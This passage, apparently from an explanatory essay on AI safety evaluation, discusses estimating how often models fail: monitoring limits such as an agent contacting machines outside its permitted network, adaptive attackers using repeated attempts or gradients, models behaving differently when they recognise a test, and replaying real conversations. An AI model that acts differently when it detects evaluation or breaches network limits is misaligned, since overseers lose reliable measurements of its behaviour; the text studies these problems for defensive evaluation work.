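All of these estimators start from a description of the failure, and the worst failure may be one that nobody has described. One of the people who later investigated the attack on Hugging Face titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). Defining events by the limits the system must respect, instead of the ways it might break them, partly solves this problem. For example, "the agent contacted a machine outside its permitted network" covers many routes that nobody has thought of, and a program can check it. Such a definition also catches harmless cases, which someone has to sort out. Replaying conversations helps too, because reviewers can find new kinds of bad behaviour in the replies. Neither method gives a probability for a failure that the reviewers would not recognise.

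Users who search for failures need separate treatment because they do not draw their queries from a fixed distribution. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a script that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone with access to the weights can do better by following gradients, the way an optimiser finds adversarial images that random noise would almost never produce. The estimate can include attackers as a separate group, with a stated method and number of attempts, but it then holds only for that method. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. They point out that, unlike forecasting from ordinary queries, optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in normal use, and that it can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

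The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even a perfect estimate of its failure rate under test would not give its failure rate in deployment. Williams and colleagues say that most current evaluations are recognisable as tests, which is one reason they replay real conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, models do not realise that the replayed conversations are a test. Replay addresses the problem well for ordinary chat but less well for agents, whose actions change their surroundings, so the replay has to invent what each tool would have returned. Replay will also miss misbehaviour that occurs only in situations that no earlier conversation contains.

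Finally, developers keep changing the system. Runs of the old version without failures do not count towards the $3/N$ bound for the new one without an argument that the change was harmless. Even a small change can make a failure much more likely, because a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to an exponent of 20.7, and reducing that exponent by a tenth makes the failure eight times as likely. Developers can repeat the estimate for each release if it takes hours, but not if it needs billions of runs. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic after release. A rise would be a warning before the first failure, provided that the failure is one the developer has chosen to measure.
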